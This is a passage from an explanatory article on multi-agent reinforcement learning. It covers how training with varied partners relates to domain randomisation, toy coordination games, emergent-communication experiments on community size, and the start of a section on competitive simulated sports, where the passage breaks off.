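# Training with diverse partners and generalisation to new ones in multi-agent learning

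## Why varying partners resembles varying the environment

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. They may be opponents in a board game, teammates in a kitchen, or cars at a junction whose aims partly conflict. An agent's partner is any other agent it trains or plays with, and a held-out partner is one it did not train with. Agents tend to do very well with their training partners and badly with held-out ones. A common remedy is to train each agent with many different partners. Similarly, robotics engineers vary the simulator in which a robot learns so that the robot can cope with the real world.

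### Other agents as part of the environment

A single reinforcement learner observes the state of its environment and picks an action, then receives a numerical reward and observes the new state. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. Its return is the sum of rewards over an episode, which is one complete run of the task. Learning means adjusting the policy to increase the expected return. Most of the theory assumes a stationary environment, in which the distribution of outcomes for a given action in a given state doesn't change over time.

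Now put a second agent in the room. What happens next depends on both agents' actions, and each agent controls only its own. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, write the situation from the side of one agent, i. The chance that its action a_i leads from state s to state s′ is the game's own transition probability T, averaged over everything the others might do (a_−i), with each combination weighted by the probability that the others' policies π_j give it:

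T_i(s′ | s, a_i) = Σ T(s′ | s, a_i, a_−i) × Π π_j(a_j | s)

The partners' policies are part of the agent's transition function, just as gravity and friction are. Changing a partner therefore gives the agent a different environment, even if the physical surroundings stay the same.

The difficulty of the learning problem depends on whether the partners also learn. If they follow fixed policies, the environment is stationary and ordinary single-agent methods suffice, as *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) points out. If they learn, an agent's best response changes each time the other agent updates its policy, as *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes. The best response is the policy that scores highest against a given partner or mixture of partners.

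An agent can overfit to its training partner even when that partner's behaviour never changes. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, compare this with a learner that memorises the one game level it trains on and fails on the next. Self-play, the usual training method, encourages this overfitting because the agent plays with copies of itself and so only has to adapt to its own habits.

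### From random simulators to random partners

Robots trained in simulation can overfit to the simulator. Simulators are cheap and safe to learn in, but they get lighting, friction and many other properties slightly wrong. Domain randomisation varies these properties at random during training, so that the learned policy works under conditions it has not seen. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to locate objects on a table from one camera image. The simulated images were not meant to be realistic. Each had its own random textures, lights and camera position, and up to ten distracting objects. The researchers reasoned that, with enough variety, real images would be just one more variation for the network. On 480 webcam pictures of a real table, the network was off by about 1.5 cm on average, with no further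 training. The error on simulated images was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so some overfitting remained. Other groups had already randomised the simulator's physics. One trained a robot to pivot a tool in its gripper under random friction and random delays, and the policy worked on the real machine.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) describes the goal of domain randomisation as maximising expected return when the simulator's properties, ξ, are drawn from a distribution that the engineer specifies, most often a uniform one over a plausible range.

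For partners, let S(a, p) be the expected return when agent a plays with partner p. Training for a single partner maximises S(a, p), and self-play maximises S(a, a). Training for a population, the set of agents from which training partners come, maximises

J(a) = the average of S(a, p) over partners p drawn from a distribution P.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, state a goal with the same form as the domain randomisation objective, except that the partner varies instead of a physical property such as friction. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explicitly compare a cooperative policy, which should work however its partner chooses between equally good options, to an object detector, which should give the same answer from any camera angle.

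Varying partners can be the same problem as varying the environment when the partners are frozen, meaning they no longer learn. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, model domain randomisation as a random draw from a set of environments at the start of each episode. The agent is not told which environment was drawn and stays in it until the episode ends. A game with one frozen partner built in can be treated as one such environment, at least if the partner reacts only to what the agent can also see. Results about random simulators then apply to random partners, to the extent that the results' assumptions still hold.

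### Two walkers in a corridor

Two people walk towards each other down a narrow corridor, and each steps to her own left or right. If both step left or both step right, they pass and score 1. Otherwise they collide and score 0. Whichever side a pair uses is a convention, meaning one of several equally good ways to coordinate that works only if everyone involved uses the same one.

A walker trained by self-play settles on a side by accident, say the right. It scores 1 with itself, so nothing in its training reveals a problem. If half the strangers it then meets keep left, its average drops to 0.5. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a nearly identical case, in which robots learn by self-play to swerve past each other but crash half the time with robots from other training runs. A test that pairs agents from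 separate runs is called cross-play. The wider goal of cooperating with a held-out partner immediately, without training together first, is called zero-shot coordination.

Suppose the walker trains with the mixed crowd instead. If it goes right with probability q, its expected reward is 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q), which is 0.5 whatever q is. Variety does not help here, because no side works with every partner, and in a single meeting the walker finds out which kind of partner it has too late to adjust. If 80 per cent of the partners kept right, the walker would learn to keep right and average 0.8, but it would have learned a local custom, and in a building with the opposite custom it would average 0.2.

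A third action lets the walker stop and wait, which takes time and is worth 0.7 with any partner. Self-play doesn't teach the walker to wait, because passing smoothly is worth 1. Against the evenly mixed crowd, choosing a side averages only 0.5, so training with the population teaches the walker to wait and raises its score with strangers to 0.7. However, the walker loses 0.3 points in every meeting that would have gone well anyway. Once more than 70 per cent of the crowd keep to one side, waiting is no longer the best response, so what the walker learns depends heavily on the make-up of P.

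Or let the same two walkers meet ten times, with no waiting, and assume that the stranger never changes sides. The walker guesses once, watches, and copies the stranger's side from then on. It can expect 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 points out of 10. Waiting every time would earn 7. Always keeping right would earn 5 on average, made up of ten points with half the crowd and none with the other half. (If waiting is allowed and the walker can see the stranger's step while it waits, it does better still to wait once and then copy, for 9.7.)

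In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) placed two agents on opposite sides of a small grid and rewarded them only when they stood on different green squares, one towards the top and the other towards the bottom. Pairs trained by self-play settled on who goes to which square, then failed with agents from other training runs. Agents trained with a population of partners did better on the same grid, but varying the grid instead of the partners worked better still.

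### A policy for everyone, or a policy that finds out

The walker that waits has a robust policy because it does not need to know which partner it has, while the walker that copies identifies its partner and adapts. Both policies raise the average of S(a, p), so we cannot tell which one an agent has learned from a report that it "generalises to new partners".

Robustness requires an option that is safe with the partners actually in the population. Hu and colleagues illustrate zero-shot coordination with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They score only if they pull the same lever, getting 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent trained by self-play learns to pull one of the nine, and agents from separate runs match about one time in nine, for an expected score of 0.11. Their method, other-play, trains the agent with a partner for whom the nine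 interchangeable levers have been shuffled at random. Because the shuffle never moves the tenth lever, the agent learns to pull it and scores 0.9 with any stranger that learned the same way.

A large and varied population does not lead to the same answer, as Treutlein and colleagues observe. If the population consists of self-play agents, every member pulls one of the nine levers, and the tenth gives no reward with any of them. The best response is to choose among the nine at random, for an average reward of 0.11. The tenth lever is safe only with partners who are also looking for a safe choice, whereas waiting in the corridor gives 0.7 with any partner.

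Training with varied partners can also make an agent too cautious. In the Stag Hunt, a standard game that Albrecht and colleagues discuss, two hunters who both go for the stag get 4 each. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets 0, while one who goes for a hare gets 3 if the other is after the stag and 2 if not. When a share q of partners hunts the stag, the stag is worth 4q on average and the hare 2 + q, so the hare is the better choice until q passes two thirds. An agent trained with too many unreliable partners therefore learns to give up on the stag, even with a partner who would have helped catch it.

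Adaptation avoids that loss but requires time to observe, a consistent partner, and memory. Chen and colleagues prove that the best policy for a randomised simulator depends in general on the history of the episode, even though each simulator alone has a best policy that depends only on the present state. If the set of simulators is finite and any two of them differ clearly somewhere, this policy's total loss, compared with a policy made for the true environment, grows no faster than the cube of the logarithm of the episode's length. This is because the agent works out which environment it is in and acts well from then on. In the corridor, the loss is half a point, however many meetings follow.

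The proof assumes that the real environment is among the simulated ones and that the agent can recover from mistakes, meaning it can get from any state to any other in a bounded expected time. Without recovery, the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the episode. In the corridor, for example, if the first collision ended the game, guessing and copying would earn 5 out of 10, no more than always keeping right.

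Even when an adaptive policy is best, training may not find it. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small signalling game. In each of 16 rounds, one player, Alice, sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters. The other, Bob, guesses the number, scoring 1 point if right and −1 if wrong, and then learns the answer. Either player can bail out of a round for 0 points. There are 24 ways to assign four letters to four numbers. If all are equally likely, a blind guess loses half a point on average, so a Bob without memory does best to bail out every time, which is this game's version of waiting. A Bob with memory can safely interpret a letter once he has seen what it stands for.

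Ni and colleagues trained a single best response on pools of Alices and tested it with held-out ones. They compared it with a system that groups the training partners, trains a specialist for each group, and chooses among the specialists during play. The two did about equally well with a small pool, but as the pool grew, the single best response did worse than the specialists and settled into a static policy. The researchers attribute this to the learning process, because a compromise that works moderately well with every partner is easy to find, while an adaptive policy needs several distinct strategies and a long memory before it does better. They designed the game to bring out this effect, so the result is only weak evidence of how often it happens elsewhere. But it shows that more variety in P can make the better of the two mechanisms harder to learn.

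### Where partners differ from friction

An engineer can set the friction in a simulator directly, but partners' strategies usually come from training runs, so P contains whatever those runs produce. Researchers can train the partners separately and then freeze them, or they can use population play, in which the whole population learns together and each member plays with the others. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that population play encourages all members to play alike in games with a shared reward. In the corridor, once most of the population keeps right, the members that keep left lose points and switch. A population of any size therefore ends up with a single convention, and an agent learns little more from training with it than from self-play.

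Population play is different from population-based training, a method for tuning the learning process. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) train many networks in parallel and compare them periodically. A network that is doing worse copies the weights and settings (such as the learning rate) of a better one, changes the settings slightly, and continues training. They used the method for games and image generation, and also for machine translation, which involves no partners. Researchers use the name loosely. Albrecht and colleagues apply it to training against a growing set of policies, and Zhang and colleagues apply it to the partner average J(a). A system can use population play and population-based training separately or together. If it uses both, the copying may reduce variety, since every copy replaces one strategy in the population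 with a duplicate of another.

Friction stays the same whatever the robot learns, but a partner that is still learning changes in response to the agent. Freezing the partners removes this difficulty during training but not afterwards, since a real stranger may also be adapting. Suppose the walker that copies meets another walker that copies. If their first guesses agree, they pass each other in all ten meetings. If not, each keeps switching to the other's previous side, and they collide every time. The policy that averages 9.5 with stubborn strangers therefore averages only 5 with another copier. A safer rule, which Treutlein and colleagues credit to work by Craig Boutilier, is to choose at random until the two sides match and then keep to that side.

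| The walker's rule | One meeting with a stranger | Ten meetings with one stranger | Ten meetings with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep right | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Always wait | 0.7 | 7 | 7 |
| Guess, then copy the partner's last side | 0.5 | 9.5 | 5 |
| Choose at random until the sides match, then stay | 0.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

Half of the strangers in this table always keep left, and the other half always keep right. Training only with such strangers would favour the copying rule and never reveal its flaw.

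The full range of partners is harder to represent in training than the range of physical conditions. Engineers usually calibrate a simulator before they randomise it, so that the values they draw surround the true one. This works for friction, which is a number with a lower and an upper bound, but strategies have no such scale, and nobody can list all the ways a person might behave. He, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks*, argue that test partners are therefore more likely to fall outside the training population than a real floor is to fall outside the simulated ones. They trained a simulated robot arm to scratch itches for a person with limited movement, using itches in three of four areas, and tested it on the fourth. One method they tried, taken from work on walking robots, gives the policy the true friction and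 payload in training and later estimates them from experience. Methods of this type did not work well here, where it is unclear which numbers would describe a person. A robot that learned to predict the person's next movement from their interaction so far did better, and it improved further when it could keep adjusting that prediction with the new person. Both steps are forms of adaptation, and He and colleagues recommend them because they do not expect any simulated population to cover real people.

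Finally, a simulator has no goals, while partners often share the agent's goal or oppose it. The agent risks mismatched conventions with teammates and counter-strategies from opponents. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, all optimal policies are interchangeable, so odd habits picked up in self-play do no harm against an optimal opponent. Self-play also produces variety in such games because, as Jha and colleagues explain, the agent earns reward by exploiting its opponent's weaknesses, so both sides have to keep changing. Teammates that have found a working convention have no reason to try another.

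In a competitive version of the corridor game, one walker scores by getting past and the other by blocking the way. A walker that always keeps right does well until it meets an opponent that has noticed the habit, and then it scores 0 every time. Tossing a coin earns 0.5 on average against any opponent, and no policy can guarantee more. Between teammates, the same coin toss loses half the points. The average over P is also a weaker assurance here than it is for friction, because an opponent may seek out the agent's weaknesses, while friction does not change to make the robot fall. An agent can have an excellent average over its training population and still lose every game to one strategy that the population lacked. Where strategies beat each other in a cycle, as they do in StarCraft II, adding the missing strategy to the population may only leave the agent vulnerable to another.

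## Invented languages: communities of speakers and listeners

A vocabulary is a large set of conventions, because any word can stand for any thing as long as speaker and listener agree on it. Researchers in emergent communication give neural networks a task that they can solve only by exchanging messages. The symbols have no meaning at first, and the networks work out a code by trial and error. Two networks that learn together often end up with a code that other networks can't use. Human languages seem to become more regular in larger communities, so many researchers expected larger groups of networks to invent codes that are more regular and depend less on who is listening.

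### The Lewis game

Most of these experiments use a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. *On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2022) uses a typical version. Each object has four attributes with four possible values each, for 256 objects in total. One network, the speaker, receives an object and sends a message of up to ten symbols from an alphabet of 20. A second network, the listener, receives only the message and assigns a probability to every possible value of every attribute. Both networks get a higher reward when the listener assigns more probability to the true values.

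Then both networks learn. The speaker uses reinforcement learning, so a message that earned a high reward for an object becomes more likely for that object. The listener sees the right answer and shifts its probabilities towards it, as in supervised learning. The first messages are noise, but by chance the speaker will send some symbol slightly more often for one kind of object than for another, and the listener learns the correlation. The speaker now earns more reward by using the symbol that way, so it does so more often, and the symbol comes to mean that kind of object.

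In a second version, the discrimination game, the listener sees a set of candidates, often photographs, and has to pick the one the speaker saw.

Neither version rewards an orderly code. Ten symbols from an alphabet of 20 allow about ten trillion messages, so the speaker can give each of the 256 objects its own unrelated string and still earn the full reward.

### New objects, structured codes and new partners

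Researchers usually measure how orderly a code is by its topographic similarity, which is high if similar objects get similar messages. They compute two distances for every pair of objects. The distance between the objects is the share of attributes on which they differ. The distance between their messages is the number of symbols one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other. Topographic similarity is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. It is 1 if both lists rank the pairs identically and about 0 if they are unrelated.

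Here are three codes for four objects:

| Object | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | KM | KM | LM |
| Red square | KN | LN | LN |
| Blue circle | LM | LM | KM |
| Blue square | LN | KN | KN |
| Topographic similarity | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

A speaker and listener who share any one of these codes will never misunderstand each other. In Code A, which is compositional, each part of a message has its own meaning: K is red, L is blue, M is a circle and N is a square. A listener that has never encountered a blue square can work out what LN means from the other three messages. It couldn't work out KN, Code B's message for a blue square, because the other three messages in that code contain no clue to its meaning.

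Code C is just as compositional as Code A, but K and L are swapped. A listener that learned Code A will therefore get the colour wrong every time it hears Code C. So a code can be perfectly compositional and extend to new objects, but still fail with a new partner.

In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) distinguishes three kinds of generalisation: to new objects, to a language with human-like structure, and to partners from an unconnected community. Most research has measured only the first two. This matters for results on community size, because readers can easily mistake a more structured language for one that is better understood.

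### Larger groups of people and of networks

Linguists have long observed that languages with more speakers tend to have more systematic grammars. In real communities, however, size is mixed up with other social factors, such as who talks to whom. Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019), in *Larger communities create more systematic languages*, therefore had 150 people invent languages in the laboratory, in groups of four to eight whose members took turns as speaker and listener. Larger groups created simpler and more consistent languages. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Community size matters when people create a new language*, small groups differed widely from one another; some never developed a systematic grammar, while others did very well.

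Galke, Ram and Raviv (2022), in *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution*, attribute the effect to limited memory. With three partners, a person can remember how each of them describes things. With seven this gets hard, so the group falls back on rules that anyone can work out. (Whether the pattern holds for existing languages is in dispute. Shcherbakova, Michaelis and colleagues (2023), in *Societies of strangers do not speak less complex languages*, report the contrary, though this doesn't touch the laboratory result.)

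The first attempts to reproduce the effect with neural networks, all from 2019, had little success. Olivier Tieleman and colleagues trained groups of up to 32 autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, and repeatedly swapped the compressing and rebuilding halves among them. Larger groups produced less idiosyncratic codes, but the gain was small, and the halves communicated in continuous numbers, which can carry much more information than symbols. Michael Cogswell and colleagues found slightly more compositional codes in larger groups, but only in a few settings. Laura Graesser and colleagues found that agents began to settle on a common language only in communities of at least three. According to Rita and colleagues' summary, community size beyond that was unrelated to how fast the agents learned, how well they performed or how well they understood each other.

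Fitzgerald (2019), in *To Populate Is To Regulate*, compared populations of two, six and ten agents on pictures of geometric shapes. She then paired a speaker from one population with a listener from another, but kept only the layers that process images and reset those that produce and interpret messages, so the two had to invent a new language together. The experiment therefore measured how useful the visual features were for learning a language, not whether agents could understand an unfamiliar one. Agents from the population of six did clearly better than those from the population of ten, and both did better than those from the population of two. Each agent went through only four pairings whatever the population size, so larger populations were more sparsely connected, which Fitzgerald suggests may have affected how the languages converged. The ranking is uncertain because she averaged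 over only four test pairs.

Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) ran the largest of the early tests, in *Emergent Communication at Scale*. The listener had to find the right picture among 1,024, using photographs from ImageNet (1.4 million everyday images) and CelebA (about 200,000 celebrity faces). They argue that a population of ten pairs should be compared with the best of ten pairs trained separately, which takes the same computing power, because an average pair is too weak a baseline. The table gives the percentage of unseen images that the listeners identified correctly.

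| Training | CelebA | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, average of ten runs | 89.00 | 96.09 |
| One pair, best of those ten runs | 90.73 | 97.55 |
| Population of 10 pairs | 91.06 | 95.78 |
| Population of 50 pairs | 90.69 | 95.29 |
| 50 pairs with imitation | 92.82 | 96.70 |
| 50 pairs with imitation and voting | 93.13 | 96.85 |

On faces, a population did a little better than an average pair and about as well as the best pair. On ImageNet, it did slightly worse than both. Populations of fifty pairs did no better than populations of ten on either collection. Two additions, imitation and voting, improved the results. For imitation, the researchers regularly picked the most successful speaker in a random sample and trained the others in the sample to send the same messages. For voting, they averaged the guesses of all the listeners at test time. Imitation makes the speakers more alike,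 so its part of the gain came from less variety among partners.

Chaabouni and colleagues also found no significant correlation between topographic similarity and success on new images, possibly because the agents describe features for which the researchers have no label, such as the angle of a smile. So for realistic pictures, structure and generalisation to new objects are separate properties, and both are separate from generalisation to new partners. Success on new images from one collection is also a poor guide to success on images from another. The average score of pairs trained on ImageNet dropped from 96 per cent to 37 per cent when they had to communicate about faces. Two pairs whose ImageNet scores were within a quarter of a point of each other scored 28 and 68 per cent on the faces.

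### Populations that learn at unequal speeds

The review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) lists two attempts to reproduce the effect of group size seen in humans. It attributes the first to Rita and colleagues, who made the members of the population different from each other.

*The Relationship Between Community Size and Iconicity in Sign Languages* points out that people each communicate in their own way, so a larger community is likely to contain more variation, and its members more often meet strangers with different knowledge and expectations. In the usual experiments with neural networks, by contrast, all members of a population have the same architecture and learning rule, and differ only in their random starting weights and in chance events during training.

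Rita and colleagues first confirmed that enlarging such uniform populations brings no benefit. They trained between 2 and 20 speakers with as many listeners, pairing one speaker with one listener at random in each round. They measured how similar the speakers' messages were, how consistently each speaker used the same message for the same object, the topographic similarity of the code, and success on objects held out of training. None of the four measures improved as the population grew, and two became worse.

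They then varied how fast the agents learn by giving each one a fixed probability of updating its network after a round, so an agent with a probability of 0.1 learned from about one round in ten. To isolate the effect of learning speed, they began with the smallest population, two speakers and two listeners, and varied the ratio between the speakers' speed and the listeners'. The absolute speeds hardly mattered, but the ratio did. All four measures improved when the speakers were fast and the listeners slow, and all four got worse in the reverse case.

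The extreme cases suggest why. If the listener learns almost instantly, it will follow any code in which each message stands for one object, however disorderly, so the speaker gains nothing from an orderly one. If the listener barely changes, it is close to a fixed environment in which only a few messages work well. The speaker therefore drops its synonyms, and two speakers with the same listeners tend to find the same messages. Rita and colleagues suspect that the codes also become more compositional because compositional codes are easier to teach to a slow learner.

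In the main experiment, every agent drew its own learning speed at random from a wide distribution. This time, increasing the population from 2 to 20 speakers, again with as many listeners, raised topographic similarity by 22 per cent on average. The speakers went from using rather different messages to using nearly the same ones, while success with new objects stayed about the same. Results also varied less between runs. The spread of the topographic similarity scores halved, and the spread in how similar the speakers' messages were fell to a tenth of its earlier value.

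This is weaker evidence for variety than it looks, because the largest mixed population still did worse on these measures than the smallest one with a well-chosen ratio of speeds. The code seems to improve because slow listeners put pressure on fast speakers, and a large random population is more likely to contain both. A small one may draw the bad combination, so part of the improvement with size probably comes from avoiding unlucky draws. An experimenter who knows about the ratio can set it directly and needs no population. Rita and colleagues also did not test any of these agents with partners from another population, so the result concerns the structure of the language and leaves open whether unfamiliar agents could understand it.

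### Listeners that learn every speaker's code

The second attempt began with a mathematical explanation of why size has so little effect. Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, asked what a listener learns if it trains with many speakers until it can't improve any further. Let p(x) be how often object x comes up, and π_i(m | x) the probability that speaker i sends message m for it. On hearing m, the best the listener can do is to assign each object a probability proportional to

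p(x) × Σ π_i(m | x)

where the sum runs over all its speakers. This is Bayes' rule applied to the speakers as a mixture. If everyone trains with everyone, all the listeners arrive at the same formula. The speakers then maximise the success of their mixture, and this goal has the same form for one speaker as for fifty.

Under this formula, the speakers also have no direct reason to agree. Suppose one speaker uses Code A from the table above, and another uses a code built from four different letters. A listener that trains with both learns both, and everyone gets the full reward. Only a clash reduces the reward, as when the same message means a red circle from one speaker and a blue circle from the other. With trillions of possible messages, clashes are easy to avoid. A person in a large group runs out of memory for new dialects, but a neural network has room for another, so the listeners learn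 the different codes and the speakers keep using their own.

Michel and colleagues call this co-adaptation, and their remedy, partitioned training, restricts who learns from whom. They tied each speaker to one listener and treated the two as a single agent. The listener learned only from its own speaker's messages, but the speaker was also rewarded when other agents' listeners understood it. Since those listeners did not adjust to the speaker, it had to adjust to them, and the agents could all be understood only if they shared a language.

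They tested it on a ring of 20 agents, in which each agent trained only with its two neighbours. They then paired agents that had never trained together.

| | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, partitioned | Attributes, standard | Attributes, partitioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with training partners | 97.1% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Success with new partners | 5.4% | 96.2% | 7.8% | 40.4% |

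With standard training, success collapsed as soon as two agents were two places apart on the ring. With partitioned training it fell only gently, to about 95 per cent on ImageNet for agents on opposite sides. The "attributes" are abstract objects like those of Rita and colleagues, with four attributes and ten values each. Success there averaged 40 per cent but varied greatly between pairs. Both kinds of training gave each agent the same number of partners, so the variety of partners can't explain the difference. The change was that, under partitioned training, one side of the conversation no longer adapted to the other.

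Once Michel and colleagues had removed co-adaptation, population size also affected structure. In populations where everyone trained with everyone, partitioned groups of 20 agents had clearly higher topographic similarity than groups of 5, while standard groups scored about the same at any size. The score dropped with even a little co-adaptation, when listeners had a one in ten chance of also learning from other speakers. In *Emergent Communication*, Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in a single pair. Speaker and listener can overfit to each other on the training objects, and limiting this made the codes more compositional and more effective for new objects.

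However, a chain of neighbours connected the new partners in the ring. Each neighbour had to understand the next, so a common vocabulary could spread around the whole ring, but no such chain connects two separate rings.

### Agents that both speak and listen

Galke and colleagues had also noticed that in most of the neural experiments, each network either only spoke or only listened. People alternate between the two, and can say anything they can understand. Of the fifteen or so neural experiments that the researchers tabulated, only Graesser's had agents that did the same.

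Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*. In their version of the game, both agents see the same small set of objects, and the speaker sends one of 100 symbols to indicate one object. Each agent uses the same network weights for speaking and listening. After every round, the listener also learns to imitate the speaker by becoming more likely to use the same symbol in that situation.

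They also measured agreement, the probability that two agents use the same symbol for the same scene. In populations of ten agents with changing roles, agreement was between 82 and 94 per cent on four collections of images and colours. With fixed roles it was between 2 and 14 per cent, but success was still 83 to 98 per cent. The fixed listeners had learned each speaker's private vocabulary, as the analysis by Michel and colleagues predicts. Imitation explains only part of the difference. Changing roles also gives listeners a use for the words they hear, because they will soon have to speak. Agents that changed roles without imitating still reached 54 to 76 per cent agreement, and on three of the four collections they were slightly more successful than those that imitated. With fixed roles, adding imitation raised agreement on the celebrity faces only from 14 to 19 per cent.

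Toquebiau and colleagues then compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents on everyday scenes with two objects, where a blind guess is right half the time. Average success fell slightly as populations grew, from 98.97 to 97.4 to 95.89 per cent, while agreement stayed at about 92 per cent. Every agent took part in about 100,000 rounds regardless of population size, so an agent had about 11,000 rounds with each partner in the group of ten and about 100 in the group of a thousand. A three-point drop is a good result given a hundredfold cut in practice per partner, and it would be hard to explain if the agents were still learning each other's vocabularies one at a time.

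A shared language is also easier for a newcomer to learn. The researchers added a fresh listener to populations of 100 agents that had reached 95 per cent success. The newcomer needed about 10,000 rounds to learn the language of a population without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 where imitation was strongest. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) reports something similar in groups of three agents, which came to share meanings and converged again after a fourth joined. In both studies the newcomer had time to learn, so neither shows what happens in the first round between two communities that have never been in contact.

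### Separately trained groups

Making two communities larger does not help them understand each other if they have never been in contact and use arbitrary symbols. Suppose somebody shuffles the 100 symbols in one of Toquebiau's communities before training starts, so that symbol 71 replaces symbol 12, and so on. The agents begin with random weights and have no reason to prefer one symbol to another, so training is just as likely to succeed, and it produces the same language apart from the shuffle. Every relabelling of a language is therefore as likely as the original. A listener from a second community who receives symbol 71 can only guess which object the speaker means, whether the communities have two members or a thousand. Two communities that each had 92 per cent agreement among their own members would average 50 per cent with each other in scenes with two objects. Longer messages convey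 slightly more, because shuffling the symbols does not change a message's length or its pattern of repetition, but not enough for the communities to communicate.

Pictures can't be shuffled in this way, because a drawing of a ring looks more like a zero than a seven, whoever drew it. People use this resemblance when they have no common code. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Communication Systems in Different Sized Populations* describes a drawing game similar to Pictionary, in which players who had to convey "museum" began with pictures that a stranger would have some chance of understanding, such as two people looking at an exhibit or a building with a dinosaur inside.

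Kim gave neural networks a channel of this kind. The speaker sees an image and draws 20 straight lines, each defined by its endpoints. The listener sees the drawing and chooses among ten images, one from each class in the collection. The correct image is a different picture from the same class as the speaker's, so the drawing has to convey "a seven" or "a horse" rather than just copy details. Each agent has one network for drawing and another for interpreting drawings, and all the agents in a group play with one another.

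For each group size, Kim trained 16 groups that had no contact with each other, and then had speakers from one group draw for listeners from another. Each group trained until its members understood one another 95 per cent of the time on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or 60 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. If the training time had been fixed instead, large groups might have done better or worse with strangers just because they had trained more or less thoroughly.

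| | Success with strangers, group size 1 | Success with strangers, largest group | Success within the group | Blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (largest group: 256) | 0.229 | 0.898 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 (largest group: 64) | 0.157 | 0.460 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Other agents could barely understand an agent that had only ever drawn for itself. Agents from groups of 256 were understood nearly as well by other groups as by their own. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, though the groups there were also smaller. For digits, the median success between groups of 256 was 0.974 and the mean was 0.898, so a minority of pairs must have done much worse than the rest.

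Several checks make it likely that the number of partners is responsible for the trend. Each agent trained for about as long in a large group as in a small one. Giving a single agent a larger network brought no comparable gain. The trend also held with 10 or 30 lines per drawing, with five candidates rather than ten, with stricter and looser stopping points, and on celebrity faces.

When Kim trained one listener with many speakers, or one speaker with many listeners, success with new partners grew far more slowly than in groups where everyone met everyone. A single listener can make its speakers more alike, because they can all adapt to its peculiarities. Rita and colleagues saw a similar effect with slow listeners, but here it is harmful because the speakers in one group settle on a code that the next group doesn't share.

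Kim also measured how much the agents' drawings differed. As groups grew, drawings by members of the same group became less alike, while drawings from separate groups became more alike. In the largest groups, an agent differed only slightly more from agents in other groups than from those in its own. So these groups did not converge on a uniform style. Their members had to read drawings in many styles, and a private convention, such as a line in one corner to mean "seven", fails with any partner that hasn't learned it. A drawing that resembles what it stands for works at least a little with every partner. Training with many partners therefore favours resemblance, just as it favours waiting in the corridor, which was worth 0.7 with any partner.

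To check this explanation, Kim produced reference drawings by a method that aims only at visual similarity and involves no listener. Larger groups made drawings closer to these references, and strangers better understood the agents whose drawings were closer, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.74 in magnitude. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they combine agents from groups of every size. Resemblance and success both rise with group size, so they would be correlated even if resemblance had no effect on success. Kim also didn't run the same experiment with symbols in place of drawings, so the claim that the pictures are essential rests on earlier experiments with symbols and on the argument about shuffling. For single arbitrary symbols, that argument is close to a proof.

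The strangers in this experiment were also very similar to each other. All the groups had the same network design, images and training method, and differed only by chance. An agent with another kind of visual system might find different features of a horse worth drawing. People do, since even the drawings from the largest groups still look highly abstract to them.

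## Simulated wrestling and pursuit: past opponents and ensembles of policies

Opponents, unlike teammates, constantly pressure each other to change. In 2017, two teams with members from OpenAI studied what agents learn from this pressure. Both found that agents overfit to the opponents they train with, and tried to prevent this by varying those opponents.

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, built four two-player games in a physics simulator. Each agent controlled the joints of a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid. In Sumo, each agent tried to knock the other down or push it out of a ring. In You Shall Not Pass, one agent tried to run past the other. Kick and Defend was a penalty shoot-out, and Run to Goal was a race in opposite directions. A win was typically worth 1,000 points and a loss −1,000. A humanoid that moves at random almost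 never wins, so the agents also received small rewards for basic skills such as standing and walking, which faded out over roughly the first 10 to 15 per cent of training. After that, the agents were rewarded only for the result, but they still learned to duck under a blocker's raised arm, to feint before a kick, and to step aside at the edge of the ring when an opponent charged.

### Training against past versions

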